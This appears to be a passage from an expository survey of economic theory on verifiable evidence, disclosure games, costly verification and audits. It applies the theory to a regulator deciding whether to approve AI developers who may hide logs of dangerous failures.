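Without normality, a document has no fixed meaning, because which document the agent presents in a given state can depend on what the principal is trying to do. Bull and Watson illustrate this with an agent who holds document Q in state X, document R in state Z, and both in state Y, but can present only one. The agent wants a reward in every state. If the principal wants to reward him only in X and Y, she should reward him for presenting Q, so he presents Q in state Y. If she wants to reward him only in Y and Z,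 she should reward him for presenting R, so he presents R in state Y.

The meaning of a document can also depend on convention when the principal makes no commitment. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty (1990) in which a product has several attributes, each good or bad, and the seller has time to prove only one. Suppose there are four attributes, each equally likely to be good or bad regardless of the others. If sellers show a good attribute at random, buyers expect about 2.13 good ones whichever they see. If sellers instead follow a convention of showing the first good attribute on the list, buyers who see the first attribute expect 2.5 good ones, while buyers who see the third conclude that the first two are bad and expect only 1.5. No seller wants to skip a good attribute, so the convention sustains itself, and buyers learn more from one piece of evidence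 than they would if sellers chose at random.

Suppose the principal in the example with Q and R wants to reward the agent only in state Y. She cannot do this by always asking for the same document, because an agent in X or Z would also have it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) found that she can succeed by choosing the document at random after the agent has made his claim. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' version, an agent who claims Y must present Q or R, each with probability 1/2. He gets $1 if he presents the requested document and pays a $10 fine if he does not. An agent who holds only one document would lose $4.50 on average by claiming Y. Only an agent who holds both gains from the claim, so making it shows that he holds both, even though the principal sees only one.

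Ben-Porath and colleagues consider such large fines unnatural in many settings. A fine of $1 would be enough to remove the gain from lying, but the method does not work without a fine. If the principal asks for Q with probability q, a false claim succeeds with probability q in state X and 1 − q in state Z. These probabilities add up to one, so she can lower one only by raising the other.

The agent reports his type, the principal requests an item of evidence, perhaps at random, the agent presents an item, and the principal decides. With a single agent, this procedure can achieve anything that a longer one can. In their 2004 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein had the principal do the checking herself, but they later pointed out that the same model describes an agent who responds to requests. In both versions, the principal's power comes from choosing what to look at after the agent has reported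 his type.

### Why the order of moves matters

An opponent can also have the advantage of speaking last. Bull and Watson consider a claimant and a defendant who both know whether the state is X, Y or Z. The aim is for the defendant to pay the claimant 1 in states X and Z and nothing in Y. Only the defendant has documents. As before, the defendant can present Q in X, R in Z, and either Q or R, but not both, in Y.

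Suppose that both parties speak and present evidence at the same time, and that in state Y the defendant is supposed to say "Y" and show Q. If the claimant falsely says "X", the court sees a claim of X from the claimant and a claim of Y with document Q from the defendant. It must order no payment, or the claimant will lie. But in state X, when the claimant truthfully says "X", the defendant can produce the same combination by saying "Y" and showing Q. To deter the defendant's lie, the court must order the payment. It cannot do both, and the same problem arises if the defendant is supposed to show R.

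The problem disappears if the claimant speaks first. If she says "Y", the defendant pays nothing. If she says "X", he can refute her by showing R, which does not exist in state X. If she says "Z", he can refute her by showing Q. He pays only if he fails to refute her. In state Y he always has the document he needs, and in the other states he cannot refute a true claim. He shows only one document, but he chooses it after hearing the claim he has to refute. If he could present both at once, he could prove state Y without waiting for the claimant, which is why Bull and Watson find that simultaneous procedures are always enough when evidence is normal.

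Bull and Watson show that without normality, the principal never needs more than three stages. The parties first report their types to her in private, she then sends each a private message, and finally they all present their evidence at the same time. The reports must come before the evidence. To reproduce a longer procedure, she uses the reports to work out how it would have gone, tells each party what point he would have reached when his turn came to present evidence, and asks him to act as he would have there. If the parties all know the state, she can skip the private messages and let them report in public. Bull and Watson compare this to a trial, in which each side makes an opening statement before presenting evidence.

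Lipman and Seppi give an extreme example of how little evidence an opponent may need. As Ben-Porath and colleagues describe it, a judge must decide how much one lawyer's client owes the other's in damages. Only the defence lawyer has evidence. For each incorrect figure, she has an item that proves only that this figure is wrong, and she can show only one item. With a hundred possible figures, one item would normally leave 99 of them open.

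Yet the judge can learn the exact amount. The claimant's lawyer names a figure, and the defence lawyer then shows one item and names another figure. The judge accepts the first figure unless the defence lawyer has proved it wrong, in which case he accepts hers. If the claimant's lawyer inflated the claim, the defence lawyer could refute it and name any figure she liked, so the claimant's lawyer tells the truth. The judge does not need to know what the lawyers want or which figures are possible. But he does need someone opposing the claimant who knows the truth and gains by exposing a lie, and a regulator dealing with one secretive company may not have such an opponent to rely on.

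A limit on how much an agent can show at one time matters less if he gets several chances. *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008) studies agents whose types determine which messages they can send. When an agent can send any combination of his messages, an extended version of the revelation principle holds. In an early version of the paper, which Bull and Watson discuss, the agent could send only one message in each period but could continue until he had sent them all. He announced his type and then sent every message he had, so the evidence was still normal and the limit did no harm.

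If some combinations remain impossible, single-round procedures are no longer enough. Deneckere and Severinov find that much then depends on whether the principal can punish each agent. If there is an agent she cannot punish, she can achieve more by having the agents reveal their evidence gradually. Deneckere and Severinov see this as the foundation for a theory of debate. It is consistent with Bull and Watson's three-stage result, which covers only procedures in which each party presents evidence once.

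### Making the evidence part of the outcome

All these complications come from keeping the decision separate from the evidence. Strausz proposes treating them as a single outcome, a decision together with the item of evidence the agent must present to get it. If the agent does not have the item, the outcome is worth so little to him that he will never choose it.

In the grant example, the funder first asks applicants for their grade as cheap talk and then assigns each of them a contract. Those who say they are weak must submit the verifiable claim "weak" and get nothing. Those who say they are adequate or strong must submit the claim "strong" and get the grant. An adequate applicant can now be honest about his grade, because his contract specifies which claim to submit. A weak applicant who said he was adequate would get a contract he could not fulfil.

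Combining the decision and the evidence in one contract works for any pattern of evidence. The theorist chooses an item of evidence for each type's contract and checks that no type prefers another contract that it could fulfil. The revelation principle then holds without requiring the nested range condition or normality. Strausz acknowledges that Kartik and Tercieux had already combined decisions and evidence in this way for a different purpose.

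Strausz's contracts give the principal more power than the earlier models do. In Green and Laffont's model, the agent may make any claim in M(θ), and the principal can only choose how to respond. Bull and Watson treat evidence as inalienable, so the agent may always present a different item or none. Deneckere and Severinov also leave the choice to the agent, though a punishment can discourage particular choices. Under Strausz's contracts, the agent chooses from a menu but must then present the item the contract names. Strausz concedes that this may be too coercive for some settings, and mentions the right to remain silent.

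Strausz shows that a principal without such contracts can achieve the same results if she can let agents add cheap talk to their evidence and can also refuse certain evidence, including silence. Refusing evidence is the harder of the two. To see why cheap talk helps, suppose the funder wants to pay adequate applicants from one fund and strong applicants from another, and applicants do not care which fund pays them. Both types submit the claim "strong", so she needs an extra remark to tell them apart.

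An example from Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz shows what an agent can achieve by staying silent. Suppose an employee speaks either French or German and can either prove which or stay silent. The firm wants to send a French speaker to Lyon and a German speaker to Berlin, but each would prefer the other city. The firm cannot dismiss or fine anyone. If the employee may stay silent, the firm still has to send him to one of the cities, so the type who prefers that city will stay silent. If the firm can instead make him choose between showing a French certificate and going to Lyon, or showing a German one and going to Berlin, he has to go where the firm wants him.

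Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz call this power "control over the presentation of evidence" and give two conditions, either of which makes it worthless in a mechanism without randomness. One is that some decision is the worst possible for every type. The principal can then attach that decision to any evidence she wants to exclude. The other is that every item an agent might present, including silence, is the full evidence of some type, so she can treat whoever presents it as that type. The employee example meets neither condition, because the two types disagree about which city is worse, and silence is not the full evidence of either type. If evidence is normal and either condition holds, random requests also do not help.

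Whether a principal has this control depends partly on which contracts the courts will enforce, so legislators can grant it or take it away. But it would not help the regulator in version B, where evidence is normal and both conditions hold. Refusal is the worst decision for every developer, and a safe developer's full evidence is silence, while a risky developer's is the log. Any contract that a safe developer can fulfil requires only silence, so a risky developer can fulfil it too. Control lets the principal hold the agent to the contract he has chosen, but to discover that the log exists she needs a power to search, which Ben-Porath and colleagues describe as a reversal of the property rights over evidence.

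## When does power over evidence achieve more?

Since a developer can always hide evidence, developers with more evidence must do at least as well under any rule as those with less. This suits the regulator in version A, where only a safe developer has a certificate. In version B, only a risky developer has a log, and the regulator needs some further power to treat that developer worse than one without a log.

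### The withholding constraint

Suppose that every type of agent wants the same thing, as developers do if they all want approval. Let x(θ) be the reward that type θ ends up with under some rule, such as its probability of approval. If type θ can present everything that type θ′ can, then θ can copy whatever θ′ does to earn its reward. This is true even if the rule involves several rounds or random requests, because θ has an answer available wherever θ′ has one. Therefore

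x(θ) ≥ x(θ′) whenever E(θ′) ⊆ E(θ).

The withholding constraint takes this form when the agent's preferences do not depend on its type. All types would then choose the same option, so the principal can separate them only by evidence, and only in favour of the type that has more of it. If types wanted different things, the principal could sometimes separate them by letting each choose the option it preferred. When evidence is normal, the withholding constraint is the only restriction on the principal.

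### The developer example solved

Suppose in this example that 80 percent of developers are safe. For the regulator, approving a safe system is worth 1, approving a risky one is worth −10, and refusing either is worth 0. If she knew every developer's type, she would approve only the safe ones, for an expected payoff of 0.8 per application.

In version A, she gets the full 0.8 by refusing every developer that does not show a certificate. This penalizes silence, but only risky developers have to stay silent, so it doesn't affect any developer she wants to approve.

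In version B, a risky developer can do anything that a safe one can, so x(risky) is at least x(safe). The regulator's expected payoff is therefore

0.8 × x(safe) − 0.2 × 10 × x(risky) ≤ −1.2 × x(safe).

The best she can do is refuse everybody, which gives her a payoff of 0. If she lost only 2 by approving a risky system, she would approve everybody, for an expected payoff of 0.4. Either way, she makes the same decision as she would if no developer had evidence.

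This assumes that approval is the only thing at stake. If the regulator can also pay developers, the constraint applies to approval and money together, and she can satisfy it by buying the logs. Suppose approval is worth 3 to a developer, in the same units as the regulator's payoff. If she offers slightly more than 3 for a damaging log, risky developers will hand over their logs and accept refusal, while safe ones stay silent and get approval. The payments cost her 0.6 per application on average, leaving 0.2 of the original 0.8. Paying for damaging logs also rewards developers for having dangerous failures on record, so it may attract applicants who never had a system worth approving.

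Ordering developers to hand over any log of a dangerous failure does not help, because a risky developer can say it has no such log, as a safe one would, and nobody can refute it. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with a pianist. Someone who can play can prove it by playing a piece, but making random noises does not prove that someone cannot play, because a good pianist could make the same noises. Ben-Porath and Lipman argue that even the harshest law only gives people a strong incentive to present their evidence. In version B, a fine for failing to produce a log would also fall on safe developers, and a large enough fine would stop them from applying.

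An order does work for an item that always exists, like the bank statement for March. Suppose every developer already has to keep a numbered register of incidents. Only a safe developer can then show a clean register, so version B has become version A. This change comes from the duty to keep the register rather than from the order.

Ben-Porath and Lipman contrast legal orders with the case of a planner who can seize documents from a known bank safe, so that the agent's incentives no longer matter. Suppose that the regulator in version B can search a developer's files and finds an existing log with probability q. A risky developer that imitates a safe one now succeeds only if the search fails, so the constraint weakens to

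x(risky) ≥ (1 − q) × x(safe).

The constraint disappears if q is 1, meaning that searches find every log. If the regulator approves every developer for whom a search finds nothing, her expected payoff is 0.8 − 2(1 − q), excluding the cost of searching. This is positive when searches find more than 60 percent of logs, and it is 0.6 when they find 90 percent.

She can do better still by adding a penalty for concealment, which now falls only on developers caught with a log. Concealment does not pay if

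q × penalty ≥ (1 − q) × value of approval.

If searches find a quarter of logs, a penalty of three times the value of approval is enough to ensure that risky developers gain nothing by applying and hiding their logs. The threat of an unreliable search can therefore achieve the full 0.8, provided that developers believe the regulator will carry it out.

### What commitment adds

In these calculations, the regulator announces a rule and keeps to it. Many courts and regulators cannot commit to a rule and instead respond to the evidence they receive. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, identify a class of situations in which they do just as well as if they could commit.

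They assume that the agent holds some pieces of evidence, can reveal all or only some of them, and wants the highest possible reward whatever his type. The principal wants the reward to be as close as possible to the right one for his type. Her payoff must fall as the reward moves away from a single peak in either direction, even when she is unsure of the type and averages over several. She sets a reward for each disclosure and does not randomize.

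In their main example, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean who wants to pay him what he is worth. With probability 1/2, he has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. With probability 1/4 he has good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90, and with probability 1/4 he has bad evidence and is worth 30. If the dean makes no commitment, he shows good evidence and hides bad evidence. She pays 90 for good evidence, and for silence she pays the average value of the other two types:

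(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

The dean would like to tell these two types apart, because she overpays one by 20 and underpays the other by 10. She could persuade the professor with bad evidence to reveal it, but only by committing in advance to pay at least as much for it as for silence. She would then know that he was worth 30 and still have to pay him 50 or more. Hart and colleagues show that, in general, an optimal rule separates a type with more evidence from a type with less only if the type with more evidence is worth more.

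The result can be checked on the example where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of agents hold evidence, and the receiver values silent agents at 0.414. Suppose that she can instead commit to any reward s for silence, and wants to minimize her expected squared error. An agent who proves a value x above s gets x. An agent with evidence of a value below s must get at least s, by the withholding constraint, so she can do no better than give him exactly s. Agents without evidence also get s. Her expected squared error is

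L(s) = ½ ∫₀¹ (x − s)² dx + ½ ∫₀ˢ (x − s)² dx = 1/6 − s/2 + s²/2 + s³/6.

The first integral covers agents without evidence, and the second covers agents whose evidence is below s. Setting the derivative to zero gives s² + 2s − 1 = 0, the same equation as before, so the best reward for silence is again √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The two answers agree because raising s slightly changes the behaviour only of agents whose values are very close to s, and her error on those agents is close to zero.

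| Reward for silence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | 0.066 |
| 0.414 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 |

A receiver who commits to treating silent agents as worthless gets everyone with evidence to disclose it. But she underestimates the agents without evidence so much that her error is twice the 0.083 she would get by ignoring all disclosure and guessing 0.5 for everyone.

The result needs one further assumption, because a game without commitment can have several equilibria. Hart and colleagues show this by splitting the professors with good evidence into two types. One has only an acceptance letter and is worth 102 (probability 0.2), and the other has both an acceptance and a rejection and is worth 42 (probability 0.05). In one equilibrium, nobody shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone the average, 60. If a professor showed an acceptance letter, the dean would suspect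 him of hiding a rejection and pay him less than 60.

To rule this out, Hart and colleagues assume that agents lean slightly towards the truth. An agent reveals everything if this is as good for him as revealing part, and there is a tiny chance that he reveals everything even when revealing part would be better for him. The dean then attributes a lone acceptance letter to the professor who has nothing else and values it at 102, so staying silent is no longer worthwhile. Only these "truth-leaning" equilibria are sure to match the best rule under commitment. A principal who expects agents to settle on a worse equilibrium could still gain by committing.

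When a record has many parts, leaning towards the truth can lead people to disclose bad results they could have hidden. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang 2019) considers a hedge fund that traded privately before opening to outside investors. The investors do not know when trading began, so the manager can drop the earliest results and present the rest as the whole record. In equilibrium, some managers still disclose early losses. If every manager with a mostly losing record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of a missing record that a manager with only slightly more losses than gains would prefer to show hers in full.

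Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to silence. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's refusal to provide information against him. A court that merely responded to the evidence would draw an adverse inference from silence. Since commitment cannot improve on this response, they conclude that the law should allow the inference. They note that England has allowed it since 1994, and warns suspects that their defence may be harmed if they fail to mention something they later rely on in court. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the court cares only about matching the punishment to the crime. A legislator might also want to protect suspects from pressure to speak, which the model does not include.

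Some experimental evidence also suggests that people do not behave as the theorem predicts. In a paper also called *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay found that commitment did change outcomes, which they attribute to people's aversion to lying.

The theorem also depends on the principal wanting to give the agent an accurate reward. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) includes an application in which a buyer can prove how much she values a good to a monopolist, who then sets a price. Full disclosure never benefits her, because the seller would charge her entire valuation. Unraveling fails, and almost any pair of payoffs that could result from giving the seller some information about her can also arise in an equilibrium of voluntary disclosure. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which equilibrium the parties expect.

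### Several agents with separate information

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, show that in a broad class of problems commitment is no more useful to a principal who deals with several agents than to one who deals with a single agent, even though she could play several agents off against each other. One of their examples is a dean who has one job to give to any of several departments, each of which knows how good its own candidate is.

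They assume that each agent's evidence is normal and that the agents' types are independent, so one department's information reveals nothing about another's. The principal's payoff is a sum of one term per agent, and each agent's type determines how much weight she puts on what that agent gets. Different types of the same agent may want opposite things, as when some residents want the state to build a hospital and others do not, but their preferences cannot differ in more complicated ways.

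Under these assumptions, the principal can achieve her best outcome without commitment or randomization. The agents' strategies come from separate games in which each agent tries to influence the principal's estimate of his own value. The agents would not change their behaviour if they knew what the others had disclosed.

Commitment does not help the principal separate types that it cannot tell apart in equilibrium. A type worth more than the average of such a group would want to separate itself, so if it has not, it must lack the evidence to do so, and no promise from the principal can change that. A type worth less than the average may have evidence, but the principal has no reason to reward it for disclosing, just as the dean had no reason to pay the professor for disclosing bad news.

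In Dye's model, agents have either conclusive proof of their value or none. Let vᵢ* be the correct estimate of agent i's value when he shows nothing. In the example with evenly spread values and a one-half chance of evidence, vᵢ* is 0.414. Under the best rule, the principal favours the agent with the highest vᵢ*. He gets the job unless another agent proves a value above his vᵢ*, in which case the job goes to whoever proves the highest value.

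Suppose that department 1 has evidence half the time and department 2 has it 90 percent of the time, with candidates' values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both. When a department shows no evidence, the dean estimates its candidate's value at 0.414 for department 1 and 0.240 for department 2, and so favours department 1. If department 2 proves that its candidate is worth 0.35 and department 1 shows nothing, department 1 gets the job. Department 1 benefits from often having no evidence, because its silence is a weaker sign of a poor candidate.

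### Opponents who know the truth

The departments know nothing about each other's candidates, so none can expose another. A principal can achieve much more if somebody else knows the truth, even if that person has no evidence. Ben-Porath and Lipman describe a procedure that would solve version B without any search.

Suppose approval is worth 100 to a developer, and a rival company knows whether the developer is risky but cannot prove it. The developer claims to be safe or risky, and the rival then accepts or challenges the claim. The regulator acts on the claim either way. If the rival challenges it, the developer pays a fine of 150, plus another 1 unless it produces a log. The rival then receives 150 if the developer's response shows the claim was false, and pays 150 otherwise.

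A challenged developer that has a log will produce it, because the approval and the main fine are already settled and producing the log saves 1. The rival therefore profits from challenging false claims and loses from challenging true ones. A risky developer that claimed to be safe would be challenged and get 100 − 150 = −50, so it does better to admit the risk and forgo approval. Safe developers claim to be safe, nobody challenges them, and nobody pays anything.

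The developer has the same evidence as before and still chooses whether to present it. But a risky developer can no longer get the same result as a safe one by copying its behaviour, because the rival responds differently to the same claim when a risky developer makes it. The withholding constraint applied when the developer faced the regulator alone.

Ben-Porath and Lipman find that procedures of this kind need very little evidence. Their condition, measurability, requires that whenever the right decision differs between two states, at least one agent has different evidence in those states. When agents' preferences do not depend on the state, no procedure can work without measurability. With at least two agents and large enough fines, the condition is also sufficient. All the regulator needs to know about the agents' preferences is a limit on how much the decision can matter to them. The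 procedure still works if agents can forge logs, provided that forging a log costs more than the small discount for producing one.

However, the procedure puts a heavy burden on the rival. If he challenges a safe developer by mistake, the developer loses 151 and he takes a loss as well. The developer pays the main fine after any challenge, even one that fails, which would be hard to justify to a company that had told the truth. The regulator must also be able to collect a fine larger than the value of approval, which could be enormous for a leading AI company.

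Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2024), in *Direct implementation with evidence*, achieve the same outcomes in a single round when evidence is normal. Each agent reports a state and presents one item, and two agents are enough. They design the fines by sorting lies into those that another agent can refute, those that only the liar can refute, and those that nobody can refute. In their example, a government consults a construction firm and an environmental group about a project that poses a moderate threat to the environment. Only the firm has evidence to refute the claim that the threat is low, and nobody can refute the claim that it is high. In version B, only a risky developer could refute its own claim to be safe, and nobody can refute a rival's claim that a safe developer is risky.

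### Letting the planner choose the evidence

Kartik and Tercieux ask what their hypothetical planner would gain from choosing the evidence as well as the decision. All the agents know the state. They only talk, and the planner then tells each of them which item of evidence to present. A rule succeeds only if every equilibrium leads to the right decision in every state.

The right decision in state θ is f(θ). If the true state is θ′ but all the agents claim that it is θ, a planner without evidence can detect the lie only through their preferences. She needs an agent who prefers some other decision to f(θ) in state θ′ but would not prefer it in state θ. By asking for that decision, the agent reveals that the others are lying. Maskin showed that a planner without evidence can succeed only if such a preference reversal exists whenever f(θ) and f(θ′) differ.

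Kartik and Tercieux's condition, evidence monotonicity, applies the same test to combinations of a decision and an item of evidence. For each state θ, it must be possible to choose an item eᵢ*(θ) that each agent i can present without cost. Then, whenever f(θ) and f(θ′) differ, there must be some agent i, decision a and item e such that

Uᵢ(f(θ), eᵢ*(θ), θ) ≥ Uᵢ(a, e, θ) but Uᵢ(f(θ), eᵢ*(θ), θ′) < Uᵢ(a, e, θ′).

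Here Uᵢ is the agent's payoff, including the cost of presenting the item, which is prohibitive if he does not have it.

If the agents want the same things in every state, the reversal has to come from evidence, which can happen in two ways. An agent may be unable to present the item that the false claim requires, as when a risky developer in version A claims to be safe. Or an agent may have an item that disproves the claim, but then the planner also needs a way to reward him for presenting it.

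This second requirement matters in version B. Suppose a developer's system is risky, but the developer and two rivals all claim it is safe. Only the developer can disprove this, and it has no reason to, because approval is already its favourite decision. But if the regulator offers a small payment for the log and leaves the approval in place, the developer gains by presenting the log, so the false claim is no longer an equilibrium. In equilibrium everyone admits the risk from the start, so the regulator neither pays for the log nor approves the risky system. The developer cannot then win approval by being the only one to claim that the system is safe.

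Evidence monotonicity is necessary for success. Kartik and Tercieux prove that it is also sufficient if there are at least three agents and the environment is "economic", meaning that whatever the decision, at least two agents would prefer something else. An environment is economic, for example, if the planner can move small sums of money between agents. Every rule f satisfies evidence monotonicity if at least one agent in each state has even a slight dislike of reporting the state falsely.

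Under the same two assumptions, a planner can achieve no more by choosing the evidence herself than by letting the agents choose it. The proof starts from a standard procedure for a planner who can choose the evidence. Each agent names a state, a decision, a number, and the evidence that everyone should present. If they all agree, the planner carries out the decision for that state. If one agent disagrees, he gets what he asks for only if he would not prefer it in the state the others named. In any other case, the agent who named the largest number gets what he asks for. This last rule never produces an equilibrium, because at least two agents always want something else and one of them can name a larger number.

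The proof then uses the fact that no agent cares which evidence the others present, so each agent can name only his own item without weakening anyone's incentives. The planner now assigns agents only the items they named for themselves, so they can present those items directly instead. The contest over the largest number is artificial, and Banerjee and colleagues designed their procedure partly to avoid it.

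The equivalence can fail if the agents agree with each other. Kartik and Tercieux give an example with three agents and two possible decisions. All three agents prefer a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 2, while the planner wants the opposite. One agent can present y₁ only in state 1, y₂ only in state 2, and x in either. If he can choose, he presents x. Whatever the agents say alongside x, the planner has to respond with a₁ or a₂, and all the agents prefer that decision in one of the states. In that state, no agent has a reason to behave differently, and the planner gets the wrong decision.

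A planner who chooses the evidence can ask this agent for the state and require y₁ for decision a₂ and y₂ for decision a₁. In state 1, the agent prefers a₁ but does not have the y₂ it requires, so he accepts a₂. Kartik and Tercieux note that forbidding x would be enough. A regulator who hears only from a developer, its contractors and its investors may be in a similar position, because everyone who knows the truth wants approval.

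The power in this theorem is a form of ordered production, in which the planner bases her demands only on what the agents have told her and cannot see which items exist. Her orders help in the example because she can make each decision she wants depend on an item that the agent has only in the right state. Version B has no such item for approval, which is also why Strausz's contracts fail there. A search, by contrast, can find a log in one case and nothing in another even if both developers give the same answers. The theorem therefore shows how little an order may add when informed agents disagree with each other, but it does not limit what a search can add.

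### Choosing what to check

A partial search can be useful. The random requests for Q or R come from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model, in which a listener picks which of a speaker's claims to check. In their 2006 model, the speaker picks which fact to show. Hart and colleagues note that in both papers, the outcome of the best rule the listener could commit to is also an equilibrium outcome without commitment, although other equilibria may be worse for her.

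A small example shows the difference between the two models. Suppose an applicant may have any of three qualities, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the listener wants to accept only applicants with at least two of them. There is time to establish only one quality.

If the applicant chooses what to show, the listener makes mistakes in at least two of the eight cases. She makes exactly two if, for example, she accepts anyone who shows quality 1 or quality 2. Every applicant with two or more qualities then passes, but so do two of the three kinds of applicant with only one. Randomizing her decision does not reduce her expected errors below two.

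If the listener picks which quality to check, she can ask the applicant to name two and then check one of them at random. Applicants with two or three qualities always pass, and applicants with none always fail. An applicant with only one has to name another that he lacks, so he passes half the time. The expected number of mistakes in eight cases falls from 2 to 1.5.

The listener loses this advantage if the applicant can predict what she will check. If she always checks the first quality named, an applicant with only one quality will name it first and so, in effect, choose what to show. In version B, a risky developer that chooses what to show will never show the log, but a regulator who chooses where to look will find it if she looks in the right place and the developer could not predict her choice and move it.

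## How often must an auditor search?

Searches cost money and can miss a log that exists, so a regulator wants to run as few as possible. An order to produce the log fails in version B, but she can instead search some of the developers that deny having one and fine any found to have it.

Suppose that a licence is worth 10 to a developer. A risky developer that admits to its log gets no licence and pays nothing. If it hides the log, the regulator finds it with probability p, and the developer then loses the licence and pays a fine F. The earlier condition for deterring concealment, p × F ≥ (1 − p) × 10, then becomes

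p ≥ 10 / (10 + F).

With a fine of 40, p must be at least 0.2. This probability depends on how often the regulator searches and how often a search finds an existing log. If searches find only half of existing logs, she must search at least 40 percent of the developers that claim to have none.

| Fine | Required p | Share to search if searches find every log | If they find half | If they find a fifth |
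|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | impossible | impossible |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% | impossible |
| 40 | 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 990 | 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A cap on fines therefore matters most when searches often miss logs. If the law limits the fine to 10, a regulator whose searches find a fifth of logs cannot deter concealment even by searching everyone.

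The bottom row illustrates an argument that Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, associate with Becker and Stigler. If the penalty is large enough, the principal hardly ever has to check, so enforcement costs almost nothing. Border and Sobel rule out such penalties in their own model because an agent cannot pay more than he has and the law limits what a principal may do to him.

Auditors can also make mistakes. Suppose a search finds a real log with probability d but also wrongly reports one at a safe developer with probability e. If the regulator searches just often enough to deter concealment, a safe developer loses 10 × e/d on average, whatever the fine. With d at 0.5 and e at 0.01, that is 0.2. But a cautious company may fear a very rare bankruptcy from a fine of 990 much more than an occasional setback from a fine of 40.

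### Which claims to check

The regulator has no reason to search developers that admit to having a log. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, applied this reasoning to finance. An investor funds a project whose return only the firm can see, unless somebody pays for an audit. The firm must pay the same amount in every case that nobody audits, because otherwise it would report whichever return led to the smallest payment.

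Townsend shows that, under some further assumptions, the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when the return is low. As in an ordinary debt contract, the firm pays a fixed sum if it does well, and otherwise declares bankruptcy, submits to an audit and pays less. The same model explains why insurance policies leave small losses to the policyholder, since checking a small claim would cost too much.

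Under Townsend's contract, the investor audits every claim of a low return, but Townsend also shows that auditing some of them at random can be better. Suppose a project returns either 100 or 20, and the firm should pay the investor 60 in the first case and 10 in the second. The investor takes everything from a firm he catches lying. If he audits every claim of a low return, a firm that earned 100 keeps 40 by telling the truth and nothing by lying, which is more deterrence than he needs. If he audits a random share a of these claims, the firm keeps 90 × (1 − a) on average by lying. This is no more than 40 when a is at least 5/9, so auditing five claims out of nine is enough.

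Border and Sobel reduce the number of audits further by rewarding honesty. Suppose a firm that reports a return of 20 must hand over all of it, unless an audit confirms the report, in which case it pays nothing. If the investor audits half of these reports, an honest firm still pays 10 on average. A firm that lies about a return of 100 keeps 80 if it isn't audited and nothing if it is. That averages 40, which is no more than it would keep by reporting honestly. The investor therefore has to audit only 50 percent of low reports, down from 56 percent.

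In Border and Sobel's efficient schemes, the principal audits low reports more often than high ones and never audits the highest. An audit never leaves an honest agent worse off. With no limit on rebates, the principal could promise enormous ones and almost never audit, but Border and Sobel doubt that agents would believe such a promise. Border and Sobel's agents care only about average payments. Mookherjee and Png found that when agents dislike risk, it is still generally best to audit some reports at random and reward those who told the truth.

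A regulator could use the same idea by taking a deposit from applicants and returning it only after a clean search. Suppose searches never miss and a developer can pay at most 10 in total. Without a deposit, the required p is 0.5. With a deposit of 4, a risky developer that hides its log gains 6 if the regulator doesn't search and loses 10 if the regulator does, so the required p falls to 6/16, or 0.375. But safe developers also lose their deposits if the regulator doesn't search them.

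### When refusal is the only penalty

With no fine, the formula requires p to be 1, because a liar has nothing to lose by trying. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a principal in this position, who has one object to give to one of several agents. She can check an agent's report at a cost but cannot use money. The paper shows that she should pick a favoured agent and a threshold. If everybody else reports a value below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the object and she checks nobody. Otherwise, she checks whoever reports the highest value and hands over the object only if the check confirms the report.

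Nobody gains by exaggerating under this rule. An agent who is not favoured can get the object only by passing a check. When the other agents are all below the threshold, the favoured agent's report makes no difference. Otherwise, he too must pass a check to get the object.

To find the threshold, suppose that a dean has two candidates for a job, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that checking either costs c. She favours candidate 1. If candidate 2 reports exactly the threshold T, the dean should be indifferent between appointing candidate 1 without a check and checking the better of the two:

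E[x] = E[max(x, T)] − c,

where x is candidate 1's value. This is the equation that *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) takes from Ben-Porath and colleagues for the case of a single agent. For evenly spread values it reduces to T²/2 = c. If a check costs 0.02, T is 0.2 and the dean appoints candidate 1 unchecked in a fifth of cases. If it costs 0.125, T is 0.5 and she does so half the time.

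The dean's calculation uses the distribution of candidates' values, which a real principal may not know. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) shows that a rule of the same form can still be optimal for a principal who prepares for the worst distribution she considers possible.

Other models fall between fines and no fines. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a principal who can impose only a limited penalty on a winner who lied. When there are many agents, she should shortlist everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then choose a winner at random. Giving weak candidates some chance of winning honestly reduces what they could gain by lying. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an auditor who can check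 only some of the agents. She combines targeted random audits with changes to what agents receive, so that her limited audits are enough to keep them honest.

### An auditor who cannot commit

All these rules assume that the regulator carries out the audits she announced. But if the threat of an audit works, every developer that claims to have no log is telling the truth. Once developers have made their claims, she would therefore rather not search, because a search would cost money and find nothing, and she would also have to pay any rebate she had promised.

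Inspection games model this conflict. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) describes them as models of an inspector who verifies that another party is following legal rules. Version B is a simple inspection game. As before, 80 percent of developers are safe, and approving a safe developer is worth 1 to the regulator, while approving a risky one is worth −10. The licence is worth 10 to the developer, and the fine of 40 goes to the treasury. A search costs the regulator 0.4 and always finds a log.

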